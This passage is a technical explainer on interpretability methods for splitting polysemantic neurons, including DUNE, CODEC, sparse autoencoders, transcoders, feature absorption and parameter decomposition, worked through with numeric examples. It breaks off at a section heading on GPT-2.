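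The new channels separate the two concepts well, but each tends to activate more strongly than the original on its own concept and go negative on the other. The rule for dropping connections can cause this. Suppose a connection lowers the original channel's activation on cauliflowers and has no effect on clocks. Its contribution is lower for cauliflowers, so the cauliflower channel drops it and the clock channel keeps it. The clock channel then goes negative on cauliflowers, while the cauliflower channel exceeds the original because it no longer has the connection that lowered its activation.

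Hesse and colleagues conclude that the residual channel carries very little information and may not need an explanation, because its activation is near zero. But large positive and negative contributions could also average to zero. The method requires class labels and separates only two concepts at a time, although Hesse and colleagues expect that repeating it would separate more.

### DUNE: splitting a neuron without labels

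Bağcı and colleagues remove both restrictions with a method called DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error". It starts by collecting the inputs that excite a neuron most. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, each input is the token for one patch. In the main experiment, they sampled two tokens from each of the about 1.28 million images in the ImageNet training set and kept the top 400,000 for each neuron, roughly a sixth of the sample. This set includes much weaker activations than PURE's 100 images per neuron.

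DUNE then computes the contribution vector for each of these tokens and scales it to length 1, so the clusters depend on which earlier units were involved and not on how strongly the neuron fired. HDBSCAN clusters the vectors and leaves out those that do not clearly belong to any cluster. DUNE represents each cluster by the average of its vectors, giving more weight to those HDBSCAN assigns with more confidence, and scales this average to length 1.

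The next step divides the neuron's weights among new subunits, one for each cluster. For each earlier unit *j*, the method compares the absolute size of entry *j* in all the representatives. A set *S* of subunits wins the connection if

ρ × (smallest entry in *S*) > (largest entry outside *S*),

where ρ is a margin between 0 and 1. The smallest set that meets this condition receives the whole weight, divided equally among its members. If no set wins clearly, all the subunits receive equal shares.

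For example, suppose a neuron responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and ρ is 0.5. The table shows three of its connections.

| Earlier unit | Dog entry | Violin entry | Ocean entry | Division of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | All to dog |
| Brown | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Half to dog, half to violin |
| Bright light | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | A third to each |

The fur connection goes to the dog subunit because half of 0.80 is more than 0.10. The brown connection goes to the violin and dog subunits together. Violin doesn't qualify alone, because half of 0.50 is less than 0.40, but the pair qualifies because half of 0.40 is more than 0.10. No set of subunits qualifies for the bright light connection.

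Each weight's shares add up to the original weight, so DUNE doesn't need a residual channel. For the toy neuron with the brown input, it gives the dog subunit weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit weights (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5). For a brown dog, the subunits give 4 and 1, which add up to 5. DUNE also divides the bias in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights. It then adds up the subunits to recover the original neuron's pre-activation, and the rest of the network continues as before.

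DUNE chooses ρ separately for each neuron. It tries 20 values, from 0.05 to 1, and keeps the one at which each subunit responds most strongly to its own cluster compared with the other subunits. The exact value matters little up to 0.95. When Bağcı and colleagues used the same ρ for every neuron, the coherence score stayed between 61.9% and 64.5% over that range, but fell to 50.1% at ρ = 1. With ρ = 1, even a tiny difference between two entries determines which subunit gets a weight, so the drop suggests that sharing undecided weights is important.

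### How many subunits

Bağcı and colleagues show neurons with one to eight subunits. A neuron with only one cluster is not split. The number of subunits depends on the settings. In DINOv2, using the top 60,000 tokens gave an average of about four subunits per neuron, and using the top 400,000 gave eight. Reducing the smallest permitted cluster from 1,000 tokens to 750 raised the average to about eleven.

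Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to produce about as many units as the sparse autoencoders in their comparison. The average number of subunits is therefore mostly a choice, not an estimate of how many meanings a neuron has. Differences between neurons at the same settings are more informative. In the run with 60,000 tokens, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

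The main test used the last layer of a medium-sized version of DINOv2. The subunits had a coherence score of 64.85%, compared with 36.2% for the original neurons and 56.92% for the most coherent sparse autoencoder. Image classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, because the subunits add up exactly to the original neurons. It fell to 82.9% with that autoencoder, which only approximately reconstructs the layer.

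DUNE's lead was smaller on the other measures. The correlation between a unit's activation and a single concept rose from 0.10 for the original neurons to 0.34 for DUNE's units, but one sparse autoencoder reached 0.33. The vision-language judges ranked DUNE second of twelve methods, behind semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations by adding up learned patterns in positive amounts. Replacing the real activations with that approximation lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

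The comparison isn't entirely even, because DUNE uses more information. Each of the 768 neurons adds up the outputs of 3,072 earlier units. DUNE uses all 3,072 outputs, while the sparse autoencoders use only the 768 sums. Bağcı and colleagues also tested a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it uses the same 3,072 numbers as DUNE. It scored only 35.8% for coherence, so the extra information alone is not enough for a high score. However, this transcoder had the simplest design, and the sparse autoencoder with that design also scored badly.

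The results on other networks were mixed. The table gives the scores for the original neurons, DUNE and the best sparse autoencoder on each measure, in that order.

| Network | Coherence score | Correlation with one concept | DUNE's rank with the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, medium | 36%, 65%, 57% | 0.10, 0.34, 0.33 | 2nd of 12 |
| DINOv2, large | 30%, 66%, 61% | 0.10, 0.30, 0.37 | 3rd of 6 |
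| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 36%, 71%, 59% | 0.11, 0.43, 0.45 | 1st of 12 |
| SigLIP2, trained on images and text | 35%, 68%, 56% | 0.12, 0.24, 0.23 | 2nd of 6 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network | 10%, 33%, 30% | 0.18, 0.19, 0.33 | 4th of 6 |

DUNE had the best coherence score in every network, but on ConvNeXtV2 its correlation with a single concept was barely higher than the original neurons'. Its advantage in accuracy also varied between networks. On ViT-B/16, no sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 percentage points, so an exact sum made little practical difference.

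### What the contributions add

Even an arbitrary division of a neuron into eight parts could make the parts look purer. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 by assigning each neuron's weights to random groups. They also replaced HDBSCAN with k-means, and tried clustering the layer's own activations instead of the contributions.

| How the units were formed | Coherence score | Correlation with one concept | Rank with the judges |
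|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of weights | 36% | 0.13 | 4th of 5 |
| Contributions, k-means | 53% | 0.36 | 2nd of 5 |
| Contributions, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 65% | 0.34 | 1st of 5 |
| Activations, HDBSCAN | 80% | 0.26 | 3rd of 5 |

(Clustering activations with k-means came fifth with the judges.)

The random groups were hardly better than the original neurons, even though they also add up exactly to those neurons. This is the clearest evidence that contributions carry information about meaning. The coherence score can mislead because it measures similarity between activations, which favors the method that clusters those same activations. That method had the highest coherence, but DUNE did better on the two measures that rely on other models.

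### Language models

DUNE worked less well on language models. Bağcı and colleagues applied it to two small models, Google's Gemma 3 270M and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B, and split the neurons in each tested layer into about 26 to 28 subunits on average. The sums were again exact, so the models' predictions did not change.

In one Gemma layer, a language model judge tried to pick out, from five passages, the one that did not activate a given unit. It succeeded in 20.8% of trials for DUNE's subunits, 20.3% for the original neurons and 29.1% for the best sparse autoencoder. Chance is 20%, so by this test the judge could detect almost nothing in common among the passages that activated a subunit. DUNE had the best score in this layer on a test of how well a written explanation predicts how strongly a unit activates, but the correlation was only 0.083.

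The intruder result depends heavily on what counts as an activating passage. Most latents of a sparse autoencoder are exactly zero on most text, but DUNE's subunits usually have some small value, so the standard test can count a passage that barely activates a subunit as an example of what it responds to. When only passages with at least 75% of the subunit's maximum activation counted, the judge's accuracy rose to 38.3%, still below the 42.6% for one of the sparse autoencoders. DUNE's subunits therefore seem to have recognisable meanings when strongly active, but not across their whole range.

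Some examples are convincing. One Gemma neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and DUNE split it into 24 subunits. The six with published descriptions respond to wailing sounds, sports statistics, measurements, definitions in Java-like code, copyright notices and mathematical notation. Other descriptions suggest the method can divide a neuron by narrow patterns in the text. For example, one subunit of another neuron responds to the opening lines of scripts, such as those that name the programming language.

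In these models, the units that DUNE splits write directly to the residual stream. There is little reason to expect the stream's coordinates to match single concepts, so it is unsurprising that the units mix so many concepts. The units' inputs, however, come from hidden neurons and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

### Limits of splitting neurons one at a time

DUNE's subunits are dense, meaning that most are non-zero on most inputs, and they can be negative. Both properties follow from the exact sum. Each subunit is a weighted sum without a nonlinear function, and nothing pushes it to zero when its concept is absent. In the toy example, the violin subunit gives 1 on a brown dog because it has half the weight for brown. DINOv2's last layer has about 6,000 subunits after splitting, and one can't simply read off the few concepts present in an image. Bağcı and colleagues still used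 subunits to remove chosen objects from image captions.

DUNE also treats each neuron separately, so many subunits may represent the same concept. If dogs activate 50 neurons in a layer, up to 50 of them may get a dog subunit. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing duplicate subunits, but the sum would no longer be exact. Superposition causes a more serious problem. A feature spread over many neurons is only partly present in each, so splitting neurons one at a time produces fragments without showing that they belong together.

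The method so far works only for linear layers and for convolutions that look at a single position, where each contribution is a weight times an input. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, combine their inputs in a more complicated way, and Bağcı and colleagues leave them to future work. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single graphics processor, though the researchers describe their implementation as unoptimised.

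Like the methods that cluster inputs, these methods can't find a meaning that is absent from the data. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) avoids this limitation by using no inputs. Its method rotates a language-model neuron's weights towards directions that favour small groups of words, but the parts it finds add up only approximately to the original weights.

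### Contributions to the network's output

Contributions can also measure how a neuron affects the network's output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use them this way in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, with a method called CODEC. For each of 50,000 images, they measured how much every channel in a layer of ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the network's highest-scoring class. A highly active channel can have a negative contribution if its activity lowers that score.

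They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations. Each item in its dictionary, which they call a mode, is a group of channels that tend to influence the output together. In the middle layers, these modes matched image classes better than modes from activations did, although the autoencoder had no access to the class labels. Two modes associated with violins picked out shiny wood and hands, among other things.

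Melander and colleagues tested whether the modes matter for the network's decisions by removing the channels with the largest weights in them. Removing 2% of the channels for the black widow spider class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified the important channels more reliably than activation modes.

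CODEC doesn't divide a neuron's weights, but it can assign the same channel to several modes. This could help when two concepts reach a neuron through the same connection, a case DUNE can't handle. If dogs and violins also activate different neighbouring channels, and those channels influence the output together with the mixed one, CODEC could place the two concepts in separate modes. Melander and colleagues did not test this directly. Their ablations were less effective in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50, and they have not yet used CODEC to interpret a language model.

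## Splitting the activity of a whole layer

When a feature is spread over many neurons, it may affect each one too weakly to show up among the inputs that excite that neuron most. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes an extreme case, a feature for Arabic script in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The feature's direction had coefficients of at least 0.1 in size for 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative, so those neurons fire less when the feature is present. Across all the neurons' top 20 examples, only one contained Arabic script, so someone who looked only at each neuron's strongest inputs would almost certainly have missed the feature.

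Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks that didn't mix features by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common contexts, each with a different right answer. If the neuron turns on in one context, the model can predict that answer with certainty but can only give the other three answers equal probability, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction equally between two answers, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues instead left the network as it was and split the layer's activity afterwards.

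### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of all the neurons in a layer, **a**, and turns them into a longer list of numbers, **f**, with one number for each latent in its dictionary. This first step is the encoder:

**f** = ReLU(*W*(**a** − **b**) + **c**),

where *W* is a matrix of learned weights and **b** and **c** are learned biases. On any one input, most of the numbers in **f** should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents that remain. Each latent *i* has a direction with one entry per neuron, and the decoder multiplies that direction by *f*ᵢ, adds up the results, and adds **b**. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

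‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ,

where **â** is the rebuilt list of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink the values in **f** and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

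For a single neuron *j*, the result is a sum:

*a*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*D*ⱼᵢ + *e*ⱼ,

where *D*ⱼᵢ is the entry for neuron *j* in the direction of latent *i*, and *e*ⱼ is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Each term *f*ᵢ*D*ⱼᵢ is one latent's share of the neuron's activation on that input. Unlike DUNE's subunits, the shares add up to the original only with the help of the error term, but the same latent appears in the sums for every neuron, so the fragments of a feature stay together.

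Suppose a layer has two neurons, with biases of 4 and 3, and an autoencoder has learned three latents.

| Latent | Direction (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |
| Violin | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| Ocean | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

An image patch with both a dog and a violin gives activations of 10 in neuron 1 and 7 in neuron 2. Subtracting the biases leaves (6, 4). The dog latent is 1.25 × 4 = 5, and the violin latent is 6 − 0.75 × 4 = 3. The ocean latent would be negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. Neuron 1's activation of 10 is the sum of its bias of 4, a dog share of 5 × 0.6 = 3, and a violin share of 3 × 1 = 3.

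| Patch | Dog, violin and ocean latents | Neuron 1: bias and shares | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5, 0, 0 | 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Violin | 0, 3, 0 | 4 + 0 + 3 + 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Dog and violin | 5, 3, 0 | 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Ocean | 0, 0, 5 | 4 + 0 + 0 − 4 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has an activation of 7 for both the dog and the violin, but the split differs between them because it also uses neuron 2. If another dog patch gave neuron 1 an activation of 6.5, the latents would stay the same and the error term would be −0.5.

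The penalty steers training towards these latents. A dictionary with one latent per neuron would also rebuild the dog patch exactly, but it would need values of 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 7λ instead of the 5λ for the dog latent. Features that occur together can still interfere. For a patch with a dog and an ocean, each at strength 5, the encoder would compute only 1.25 for the dog and 0.2 for the ocean.

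More powerful algorithms can search for the best combination of latents for each input separately. Bricken and colleagues preferred the single-step encoder partly because it scales to more data, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. The encoder has a similar structure to a network layer, so it should separate features about as well as the network does.

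### Latents and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

The Arabic latent comes from this dictionary. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is better evidence than the match with Arabic text alone, because the autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, without information about their effect on the output.

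The researchers chose the Arabic latent and several others because they were easy to check. To find out whether typical latents were also interpretable, one researcher scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons. The score reflected how specific an explanation was and how well it fitted the activating texts and the unit's effect on the output. The researchers considered a unit fairly interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for the latents' ranges and 0 for the neurons', which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

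The ratings cover the whole range of activation, so they avoid the bias of looking only at the strongest examples. One person who had helped to develop the method made all the ratings, but a test with a language model gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations fitted the latents' weaker activations less well than their strong ones, so some latents may still have more than one meaning.

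Many later autoencoders work on the residual stream instead of a layer of neurons. The same sum then splits a coordinate of the stream, so it doesn't directly describe any neuron.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The penalty in the original method makes the values of latents slightly too low. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the correct value of a latent is 5. A value of 4.9 adds 0.01 to the squared error but lowers the penalty by 0.02, so training settles on a value below 5. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect. It makes every share in the neuron's sum a little too small.

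TopK autoencoders avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep the *k* largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent and leave any value above it unchanged. These autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately at the same sparsity, but Barez and colleagues caution that such gains do not reliably make the latents more useful in practice.

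### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activity at one place in a network but doesn't explain how the network computed it. In a transformer, the neurons are in a part of each layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which reads from the residual stream and adds a weighted sum of its neurons' activations back to it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces a dictionary that imitates this whole step. A transcoder receives the MLP's input **x**, computes a sparse list of latents **z**, and predicts the MLP's output from them. Its loss is

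‖MLP(**x**) − TC(**x**)‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ,

where TC(**x**) is the prediction. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a transcoder as a second, much wider MLP with a sparse hidden layer.

Transcoders therefore replace the neurons with new units, called latents, instead of splitting each neuron into parts. To relate a latent to a neuron, researchers must compare their weights or activations. Latents are useful because their encoder weights show which inputs activate them, and their decoder directions show what they add to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changes a model's behaviour by altering some latents and adding only the resulting change in the transcoder's output to the MLP's real output, which avoids introducing the transcoder's errors into the experiment.

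*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends transcoders over autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a purpose-built network whose true directions are known, and a transcoder came closer to those directions than an autoencoder did. The latents of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that this may suit features that span several layers.

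### Unexplained activity and unused latents

No dictionary rebuilds a layer perfectly. Bricken and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions worsened when they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, and compared this with setting the activations to zero. With 4,096 latents, the replacement did 21% as much harm as zeroing, so the latents recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. A dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The errors are more serious when they accumulate over many layers. Barez and colleagues report that when cross-layer transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the model's top prediction stayed the same for only about half of the prompts.

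Researchers often compute the reconstruction error once for each input and add it back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this, so the model gives exactly the same outputs with or without the autoencoders. But the added term has no interpretation. If a neuron responds to something that has no latent, that response ends up in the error term, and the total still equals the original activity. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right latents either, since an autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in artificial data while missing most of the features that produced it.

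In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, 168 were inactive on all 100 million test examples, and another 292 were active on less than one example in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from the interpretability ratings, so the ratings cover only the other 89% of the dictionary. They had already reduced the number of unused latents by periodically resetting them during training to match activations that the dictionary rebuilt badly.

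### Splitting as the dictionary grows

The size of the dictionary affects which latents it contains. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They call this feature splitting. One of the three latents responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

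These latents reflect real differences in what the model predicts. After a single digit in a base64 string, for example, another digit is unlikely, because the two would normally have formed one token. Some splitting goes much further, and one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

Bricken and colleagues do not see this as a failure, because the new latents usually point in similar directions. A small dictionary can therefore serve as a summary of a larger one, and the exact number of latents matters less. For a single neuron, a dog share of 3 might become a spaniel share of 3 on one image and a poodle share of 3 on another. The neuron has more listed meanings, but someone who noticed that the two directions were close could add them back together.

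*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with large dictionaries. If a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has one for punctuation in general, although the model may use that concept. A large dictionary can also merge independent features. It may have a latent for red triangles but none for red or for triangles, because training favours activating one latent rather than two.

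### Absorption

Latents produced by splitting still mean what they seem to mean. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a less visible problem, in which a latent is inactive on some tokens that fit its apparent meaning. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", which activated a latent specific to that word.

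The "short" latent represented the first letter in place of the main latent. Its direction had a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter, setting the "short" latent to zero harmed the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the component carries the information the model uses.

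The cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Two separate latents with values of 1 each incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activations with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Whenever one feature implies another, training can reduce the penalty by merging the general feature into the specific one and switching off the general latent. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, it learned a merged latent for the specific feature, and the general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

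When a neuron is split, absorption is harder to notice than a large error because the shares still add up to the neuron's correct activation. Suppose "starts with S" adds 0.5 to the neuron. On most S words, that 0.5 goes to the S latent, but on "short" it is included in the "short" latent's share.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. They expect their measure to underestimate absorption because it counts only cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes its place. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend with width and sparsity for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, so replacing the penalty with a fixed number of latents doesn't remove the problem.

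Bussmann and colleagues argue that a different training objective can reduce it. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might use the first 1,000 latents, the next the first 4,000, and so on. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

Σₘ ‖**a** − **â**ₘ‖²,

where **â**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but no room for one for "short", the S latent has to fire on "short" as well, or that dictionary will rebuild the word badly. The later latents can then add the detail.

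On an artificial hierarchy of features, an ordinary autoencoder's general latent switched off when a specific one fired, while the Matryoshka version's stayed on. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption and were better for erasing chosen concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that problems that had seemed like fundamental barriers may have fairly simple remedies. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also finds that nesting substantially reduces absorption and splitting, but that it does not fully solve them and that the same latents may not reappear when training is repeated.

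### The case for neurons

Two studies from 2026 question whether neurons are such a bad starting point. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that Llama 3.1 8B needs to match verbs to their subjects when every other unit in the same layers is fixed at its average. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, although no nonlinear function acts on them. Using the actual neurons reduced the number of units needed about a hundredfold. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, similar to the number of autoencoder latents needed.

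This shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each neuron has only one meaning. The test sentences all follow simple templates, so they would rarely reveal a neuron's other meanings.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many latents were near copies of single neurons. The paper calls a latent a neuron feature if its encoder weights and output direction both closely match those of one neuron, typically with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the latents for the smallest model and 37% for the largest, but accounted for 58 to 83% of all latent activations. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

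Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and kept only the strongest 50 or so on each token. On an automated test of monosemanticity, the neurons' strongest activations scored about the same as the transcoder's latents, but the neurons did clearly worse when the test drew on the full range of activation. A neuron feature is also active only about a third as often as its neuron, which would make sense if the latent keeps the neuron's main meaning and leaves out some of the others. These results support dividing neurons by sign and strength more than leaving them whole.

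Transcoder latents are still better than individual neurons at detecting narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it. The example that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase in 76% of cases, while the neuron's top example contained it in almost none. Transcoders can also combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active. The transcoder has latents specifically for red, each combining two to four neurons.

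Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the model itself uses those narrower units. When they replaced the MLP with its strongest neurons and a simple learned correction, the model's predictions changed less than with a transcoder, even though the transcoder rebuilt the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to rebuild may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

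The initial weights also affect which latents a transcoder learns. With random initial weights, 11% of the latents in one transcoder had encoder weights resembling those of a neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski set the initial weights to match neurons, 92% still resembled one after training, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Two transcoders can therefore fit a layer equally well even if they differ greatly in how many of their latents resemble its neurons.

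## Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders replace a layer's neurons with new units that the model itself may not use. Parameter decomposition keeps the neurons and their nonlinear functions, and writes the network's weights as a sum of simpler parts. Most of these parts should be unnecessary on any one input. The method divides each neuron's incoming weights into shares, as DUNE does, but here one part can cover every neuron in the layer. A concept spread over many neurons therefore doesn't break up into unrelated fragments.

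### A weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices

The weights between two layers form a matrix *W*, with one row for each neuron and one column for each earlier unit. Parameter decomposition writes this matrix as

*W* ≈ Σᵢ **U**ᵢ**V**ᵢᵀ,

where **V**ᵢ is a list with one entry per earlier unit and **U**ᵢ is a list with one entry per neuron. The product **U**ᵢ**V**ᵢᵀ is a matrix of the same size as *W*, and every row of it is a multiple of **V**ᵢ. Such a matrix has rank one, and here it is called a subcomponent.

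A neuron's incoming weights are its row of *W*. Leaving out the bias, the pre-activation of neuron *j* for the inputs **x** is therefore

*z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *U*ᵢⱼ(**V**ᵢ · **x**).

The number **V**ᵢ · **x** measures how strongly the subcomponent's pattern is present in the inputs and is the same for every neuron. Neuron *j* receives this number multiplied by *U*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose the toy neuron, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) for fur, snout, strings and varnish, has a neighbour with weights (2, 2, 1, 1). Two subcomponents add up exactly to these two rows of weights. The dog subcomponent has **V** = (1, 1, 0, 0) and **U** = (1, 2), and the violin subcomponent has **V** = (0, 0, 1, 1) and **U** = (1, 1).

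| Image patch | **V** · **x** for dog and violin | Neuron 1: dog share + violin share | Neuron 2: dog share + violin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 and 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Violin (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 and 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Dog and violin (2, 1, 1, 2) | 3 and 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The same method can split a neuron's outgoing weights. In the matrix that multiplies the neurons' activations, each neuron has a column instead of a row, and **V**ᵢ lists how strongly subcomponent *i* reads from each neuron.

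A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, doesn't allow that many. It also makes the directions perpendicular, even if the network's features aren't.

### Choosing where to cut

The two rows in the example can also be split by neuron, with one subcomponent holding all of neuron 1's weights and another all of neuron 2's. These would still add up exactly to the original weights, but a dog patch would need both, since both neurons respond to it. With the dog and violin subcomponents, the same patch needs only the dog subcomponent, because the violin one contributes nothing. Preferring splits that need few subcomponents on each input therefore favours the split by meaning.

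The second neuron also helps rule out the split that pairs fur with strings and snout with varnish. Neuron 1 gives fur and strings equal weight, while neuron 2 gives fur twice as much weight as strings, so no rank-one matrix can hold both neurons' weights for that pair.

Parameter decomposition divides weights, but choosing between splits in this way still requires inputs, because the weights alone do not show which subcomponents the network needs for a particular input, such as a picture of a dog. Like the other methods, it can therefore miss a meaning that never appears in the data.

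### From gradients to random ablation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD splits the network into parameter components, each of which contains a value for every weight. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. It adds up the *k* components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Another term in the training objective keeps components simple by penalising the total rank of their matrices, so a component is penalised more if it spreads over many layers or needs several rank-one matrices in one layer.

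*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identified three problems with APD. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose *k* in advance, and the method finds the right components only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients can also be misleading, because they measure the effect of a very small change. Where a function has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even if removing the component would change the output.

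Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), followed in June 2025 and uses rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. For a matrix of 3,072 by 768 weights, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. SPD also replaces the gradient estimate with a learned value between 0 and 1 called causal importance, *g*ᵢ, which is 0 if the subcomponent can be removed on a given input, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and 1 if it has to stay.

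To train these values, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number

*m*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + (1 − *g*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, one with an importance of 0.4 keeps between 40% and 100%, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The network with these altered weights must still give nearly the original output. On its own, this requirement would allow the method to give every subcomponent an importance of 1, so a second term penalises high values.

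SPD doesn't need a value for *k*, because the number of important subcomponents can differ from one input to the next. A small auxiliary network for each subcomponent predicts its importance from a single number, **V**ᵢ · **x**. SPD's creators tested it only on toy models and expected larger networks to need more capable predictors.

### Two sentences in GPT-2

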